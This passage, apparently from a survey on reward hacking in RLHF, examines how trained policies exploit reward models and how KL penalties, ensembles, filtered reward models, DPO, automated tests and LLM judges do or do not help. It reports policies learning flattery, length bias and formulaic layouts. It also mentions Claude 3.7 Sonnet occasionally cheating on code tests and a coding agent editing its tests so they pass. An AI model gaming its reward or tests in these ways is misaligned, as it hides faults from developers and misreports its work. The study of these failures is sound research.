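The "rare enough" condition is hard to meet. In the earlier example, one in a thousand of the reference policy's answers had a score 10 points too high, so the average error was 0.01. A policy only 0.1 nats from the reference can write such answers 3.7% of the time, which raises the average error to 0.37. A policy 1 nat away can write them 22% of the time.

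The penalty also applies to real improvements. Suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly 5% of the time. A policy that always answers it correctly has a KL divergence of log 20, or about 3 nats, so its penalty is far larger than those of the two bad policies above. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities have changed, regardless of the answers' quality. A policy can therefore repeat the reference policy's common mistakes without penalty.

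Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add that the labelled answers usually come from a model other than the policy. The reward model may therefore be scoring answers unlike those it was trained on, even when training has hardly changed the policy.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, measured how much a penalty limits the policy's improvement. They rebuilt the experiment of Gao and colleagues with open models and reversed 25% of the gold reward model's labels to imitate human disagreement. With one reward model and PPO, the gold reward stopped falling only when they raised the penalty's weight β to 0.2, and at that weight the policy lost a significant part of its possible gain.

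Stopping training early doesn't produce the same policy as training with a KL penalty, even at the same KL divergence. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that a run stopped early may not have found the highest-scoring policy at that divergence, and that longer training under a stronger penalty could find it.

The harder problem is knowing when to stop, since the score keeps rising past the peak. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose a warning sign:

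1. Their reward model represents each answer as a list of numbers. They record the average and spread of these lists over the reference policy's answers.
2. For each new answer, they compute the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far it lies from that average relative to the usual spread in that direction.
3. They flag the answer if, assuming a bell curve, less than 1% of reference answers would lie as far out.
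4. A rising share of flagged answers tells developers to stop or to tighten the penalty.

Miao and colleagues found that, across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model consistently appeared as outliers, while the trained policy's ordinary answers stayed near the reference policy's. They used GPT-4 to identify the exploits, so the result covers only those GPT-4 could recognise. A slightly more flattering tone might not move an answer far enough to be flagged.

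### Subtracting the disagreement between reward models

Developers can instead train several reward models and trust a score less when the models disagree. Suppose three models score two answers:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| The three scores | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 1.0, 2.5, 4.0 |
| Average | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Average minus one standard deviation | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| Average minus half the variance | 2.00 | 1.75 |
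| Lowest score | 1.9 | 1.0 |

B has the higher average score, but A wins under all three cautious rules. This is because the labels determine A's score fairly closely, while B's score depends on how each model happened to extrapolate.

Coste and colleagues subtract half the variance from the average score. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) offers a rationale for such discounts. It argues that a reward model should predict a whole distribution of possible rewards, and that the discount should follow from that distribution. One of its two ways of deriving the discount assumes that rewards follow an unfavourable distribution close to the predicted one. If the predicted distribution is a bell curve, the standard result of this approach is the average minus a multiple of the variance.

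The right multiple depends on the scale of the scores. If we halve every score in the table, the variance falls to a quarter of its original value, and with the same multiple B again ranks first, by 1.06 to 1.00. A discount tuned for one set of reward models may therefore be too weak or too strong for another.

The arbitrary zero also causes trouble when scores from several reward models are combined. Adding a constant to all of one model's scores for a prompt is harmless, but if the constant differs between models, the lowest or median of their scores is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

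Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same labels, changing only the random seed. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, gold reward didn't fall when they discounted the average score by the models' variance or used the lowest of the five scores. Averaging alone didn't prevent a fall when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Final gold reward was up to about 75% higher than with a typical single model on the noisy labels, and up to about 30% higher on clean ones. With PPO, the variance discount and the lowest score only reduced the decline, but adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss in performance. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large.

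The simulated labels contained random mistakes, not mistakes that most raters share. Eisenstein and colleagues used real preference data for two of their three tasks, and their results were less encouraging. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On familiar summaries these were almost equally accurate (71.4% on average at the largest size, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points). But two models with different pretraining disagreed about which of 16 answers was best more than half the time.

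Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining beat ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single reward models. But with every ensemble, summaries still became too short when the reward was for factual consistency and too long when it was for summary quality, and the assistant still overused formulaic layouts. All the members gave these features high scores, so there was no disagreement between scores to subtract.

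### What disagreement leaves out

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the algebra behind this failure. Write each model's error as c + u, where c is common to all the models and u is the model's own. If these parts are independent and J models are averaged, then

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J.

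Adding reward models to an ensemble reduces only the errors that differ between models. An error they all share doesn't show up in their disagreement, and no analysis of the scores alone can recover it. If every model gives an answer 2.0, its true reward may be 2.0, or it may be 0 with a shared error of 2.

If the reward models' errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging J models reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones would. At ρ = 0.5, five models are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models is equivalent to more than 2. Afrin and Shihab estimated that four actual reward models were equivalent to about 1.5. But they had to measure the errors against another learned judge instead of the true reward, and that judge's random errors look exactly like an error that all four models share.

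They also ran a test with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school mathematics problems, and five learned judges scored them. On the 120 problems kept for testing, the share of chosen answers that were correct was as follows (the last row adds the reported shortfall to each rule's result):

| Rule for choosing one of 32 answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5% |
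| Average of five judges | 10.0% |
| Average minus a disagreement penalty | 10.8% |
| Always choosing a correct answer if there is one | 36.7% |

The disagreement penalty gained one problem out of 120, which could easily be chance. Using five judges instead of one gave a slightly more reliable gain of 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). No rule achieved most of the possible gain.

Wang and colleagues compared more remedies in reinforcement learning. Their policy had half a billion parameters, their reward model agreed with the gold reward model on 85.7% of pairs, and there was no KL penalty. They averaged five runs per method and recorded the highest gold reward along the way, as a gain over the starting policy:

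| Method | Peak gain in gold reward | Gain in score at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, one reward model | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| GRPO, one reward model | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Average of an ensemble | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Ensemble minus disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case regret (their own method) | 1.43 | 2.53 |

Here the ensembles did worse than no remedy at all, partly because the comparison used peak performance. A peak shows what developers would get by stopping training at exactly the right moment, so it doesn't measure the benefit of preventing a later fall, which is what the discounts did for Coste and colleagues. Still, the result shows that discounting the score can do more harm than good.

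The methods in the last two rows both assume that the scores for a prompt could be wrong by some total amount δ, but they guard against different things. The worst-case-value method maximises the average score minus δ times the probability of the policy's most likely answer, so it spreads probability without favouring the highest-scoring answer. The regret method minimises how far the policy could fall short of the best policy for the corrected scores. Suppose three answers score 2, 1.5 and 0, and δ is 1. The worst-case-value method gives the top two answers 50% each, while the regret method gives them 75% and 25%.

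Wang and colleagues prove that the regret method earns at least as much true reward whenever the reward model ranks the answers correctly. That is a large assumption, because most of the damage described so far comes from answers the reward model ranks too high. They also propose using a stronger reward model to set δ, through a pilot comparison, and to tune the other settings, which helps only developers who have such a model.

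Other discounts rely on the assumption that fails for shared errors, though few papers state it as openly as *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026). The method reduces rewards where an ensemble's value estimates differ or simulated annotators disagree, and Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer hacking incidents in small grid worlds. The paper assumes that the expected reward error is bounded by a function that rises with these two uncertainties. When all the models and raters make the same mistake, both uncertainties are small even though the error is large.

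### Filtering what the reward model can use

Another approach tries to keep shortcuts out of the score. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, change the reward model's last layer. In an ordinary last layer, the weights can be positive or negative. Theirs describes each answer by a set of factors that can't be negative, multiplies each by a shared weight that can't be negative either, and adds up the products:

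s = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

Here θ describes the particular answer and Φ is the same for all answers. The training loss penalises both for departing from a prior distribution that favours values near zero. A factor keeps its influence only if it improves the predicted choices enough to outweigh its penalty, so factors that help on only a few odd examples tend to lose it.

Duan and colleagues tested length bias on comparisons in which the worse answer was deliberately made longer and better formatted. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.488 with an ordinary reward model to 0.123 with theirs. Since the longer answers were the worse ones, the remaining correlation probably still reflects some bias. With 40,000 training comparisons, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 68.8% to 74.2% for one small model and from 74.5% to 77.2% for a stronger one. A much stronger 8-billion-parameter reward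 model gained only half a point on RewardBench.

They then trained a Llama policy on the filtered scores and had GPT-4.1 and two human experts compare its answers with those of the policy before training:

| Judge | Trained policy won | Tie | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 28% | 22% |
| First expert, 50 pairs | 52% | 6% | 42% |
| Second expert, 50 pairs | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The first expert's result of 26 wins to 21 losses could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also weak evidence about the filter, because it was against the untrained policy rather than one trained on an ordinary reward model. Results on standard tests were mixed. For example, the score for precise instruction-following rose from 72.8% to 78.2%, while the score on a test of common sense fell from 77.2% to 74.7%.

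Miao and colleagues use a different filter, InfoRM, which trains the reward model to retain as little information about the answer as it can while still predicting the label. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, training with an InfoRM reward model reached a peak gold reward of 0.87, compared with 1.20 for plain PPO.

Both filters treat a feature as relevant if it helps predict the labels, so if raters favour flattery, it stays in the score. A lower correlation with length on a fixed set of answers doesn't rule out that the bias has moved to another feature, as Lamparth and colleagues showed.

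### Direct preference optimisation

The remaining remedies do without a separate reward model trained on human labels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, which is why Liu, Shi and Sun call it a one-stage method. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solved for the score, the formula gives

s(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z.

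This is the score for which a given policy π would be the best possible one. The constant Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers:

Δ = β [log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B))].

DPO puts this Δ into the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which is −ln σ(Δ) when a person chose A, and adjusts the policy's weights to reduce that loss. The policy is now the network that fits the human labels, but the labels enter the loss in the same way as before, and the residual is still σ(Δ) − z.

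Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made A 1.5 times as probable as before and B half as probable. The odds of A against B have tripled, so Δ is 0.1 × log 3 ≈ 0.11, and the implied chance that a person prefers A is only 52.7%. To match a three-to-one vote for A, Δ must reach log 3, so the odds must rise by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

If only one person has judged the pair, the best-fit Δ is infinite, as it was for a reward model, so the loss keeps pushing the odds apart whatever the value of β. In ordinary RLHF, developers can stop fitting the reward model early and then apply the KL penalty when training against it. DPO merges these two steps, so β is no longer a separate restraint.

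The loss also depends only on the ratio of the two changes. Halving A's probability while cutting B's to a sixth gives the same Δ as before. The lost probability goes to answers outside the comparison, which may have no labels.

DPO can't correct a fault in the labels, because it learns only from them. In the experiment by Hahm and colleagues, DPO spread the habit of mentioning AI much as PPO did. Afrin and Shihab also cite work from 2024 that measured overoptimisation in methods like DPO.

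### Automatic checks

For some tasks, a program can supply the reward by comparing the final answer with a stored one, or by running the policy's code against unit tests, which are small programs that call the code and check the results. The outcome replaces the human label and is available for every answer the policy writes. No network has to predict it, so there is no residual, and the only errors left in the score come from wrong answers that pass the check and right answers that fail it.

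A pass-or-fail reward has a useful property. Suppose that correct answers and a few wrong ones score 1, while the rest score 0. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of every passing answer by the same factor, so wrong answers that pass can't outgrow the correct ones:

| | Easier problem: correct | Easier problem: wrong but passes | Harder problem: correct | Harder problem: wrong but passes |
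|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 5% | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| β = 0.5 | 27% | 5% | 0.7% | 7% |
| β = 0.2 | 75% | 15% | 6% | 57% |

Unlike in the earlier example with a reward model, the share of correct answers never falls as β gets smaller. But on the harder problem, most of the answers that pass are wrong, which can't be detected from the pass rate alone.

In real training, all prompts share the policy's weights, so a trick for making tests pass may spread faster than the table suggests. The same trick may work on every problem, whereas each problem needs its own solution.

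A check also gives the policy nothing to learn from when every sample fails. For 59% of Afrin and Shihab's mathematics problems, none of the 32 samples was correct, so an exact-match check would have taught the policy nothing on them. On a set of programming problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters passed none of the test suites. These models were small and stronger ones would do better, but any policy will fail on problems that are hard enough for it. An exact-match check can also reject a correct answer written in a different form, such as 1/2 when the stored answer is 0.5.

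### Language models as judges

Most requests have no stored answer to compare against. For these, developers can give a language model the prompt, the policy's answer and a list of written criteria, and have it grade the answer or choose between two. Its grade or choice is then the label, and the criteria replace the instructions that human raters would have received.

Scoring answers against a written list of criteria makes the standard easier to inspect, but the judge may still apply a criterion wrongly, and the list may omit something that matters. For example, if the score is the share of ten criteria that an answer meets, and none of them concerns invented references, the policy can invent references without lowering its score.

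Developers can reduce some mistakes by repeating the comparison. Language models may favour an answer because of its place in the pair, so Eisenstein and colleagues had their judge, PaLM 2, compare each pair in both orders, eight times each, and took the majority verdict. Repetition doesn't remove a preference that appears every time. In the 2025 study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, commercial language models chose flattery far more often than people did.

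Learned judges don't agree closely with one another either. Afrin and Shihab, who use "judge" for both reward models and prompted language models, compared two judges from different model families. The rank correlation between the judges' scores was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, answers that one judge scored highly tended to get lower scores from the other, so at least one of them must have been a poor guide.

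High agreement with people can also be misleading. Afrin and Shihab describe a 2026 audit by Landesberg in which a judge chose the best of four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. The judge's overall correlation with the labels greatly overstated how well it chose, because much of the correlation came from agreement about which prompts had good answers in general. That agreement does not help when computing the policy's advantages, which depend on differences between answers to the same prompt.

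### Whether checks remove the error or move it

Some argue that these replacements remove the cause of the problem because their verdicts don't depend on anyone's impression, but others think the policy just exploits the checker instead of the reward model.

The mathematics test supports the first view. An exact-match check would have found a correct answer on 36.7% of the problems, while no combination of the five learned judges managed more than 10.8%. So does Afrin and Shihab's proof that the judges' scores can't reveal a shared error without outside information or further assumptions. They consider an exact check combined with a separate judge the most credible source of that information. An exact-match check doesn't reward length or confidence, so a policy can't learn to raise its score through either.

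Claude 3.7 Sonnet's occasional cheating on tests of its code is the most direct evidence for the second view, because passing tests was meant to be an objective standard. Tests check a program on a limited number of inputs, and a policy that can edit files may also be able to change the tests, like the coding agent in Marklund and colleagues' example.

The two sets of evidence concern different tasks. When people want only the right number, and the policy has no access to the stored answer, checking the policy's answer against it leaves very little room for error. With code, people want a program that also works on untested inputs, so part of the error comes from what the tests miss. With open-ended answers, a language-model judge's ratings have their own biases, and the results on flattery suggest that these ratings can differ from people's judgments more than a reward model's scores do.

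Moving the error into a test suite can still be worthwhile. If a policy's answer passes because of a gap in the tests, a programmer can read the answer, add a test and rerun every earlier answer with almost no effort. Developers would need new comparisons and another round of training to correct the same fault in a reward model, and couldn't be sure the correction would hold for other answers. But someone has to notice the gap in the tests first, and they can't see it from the pass rate.
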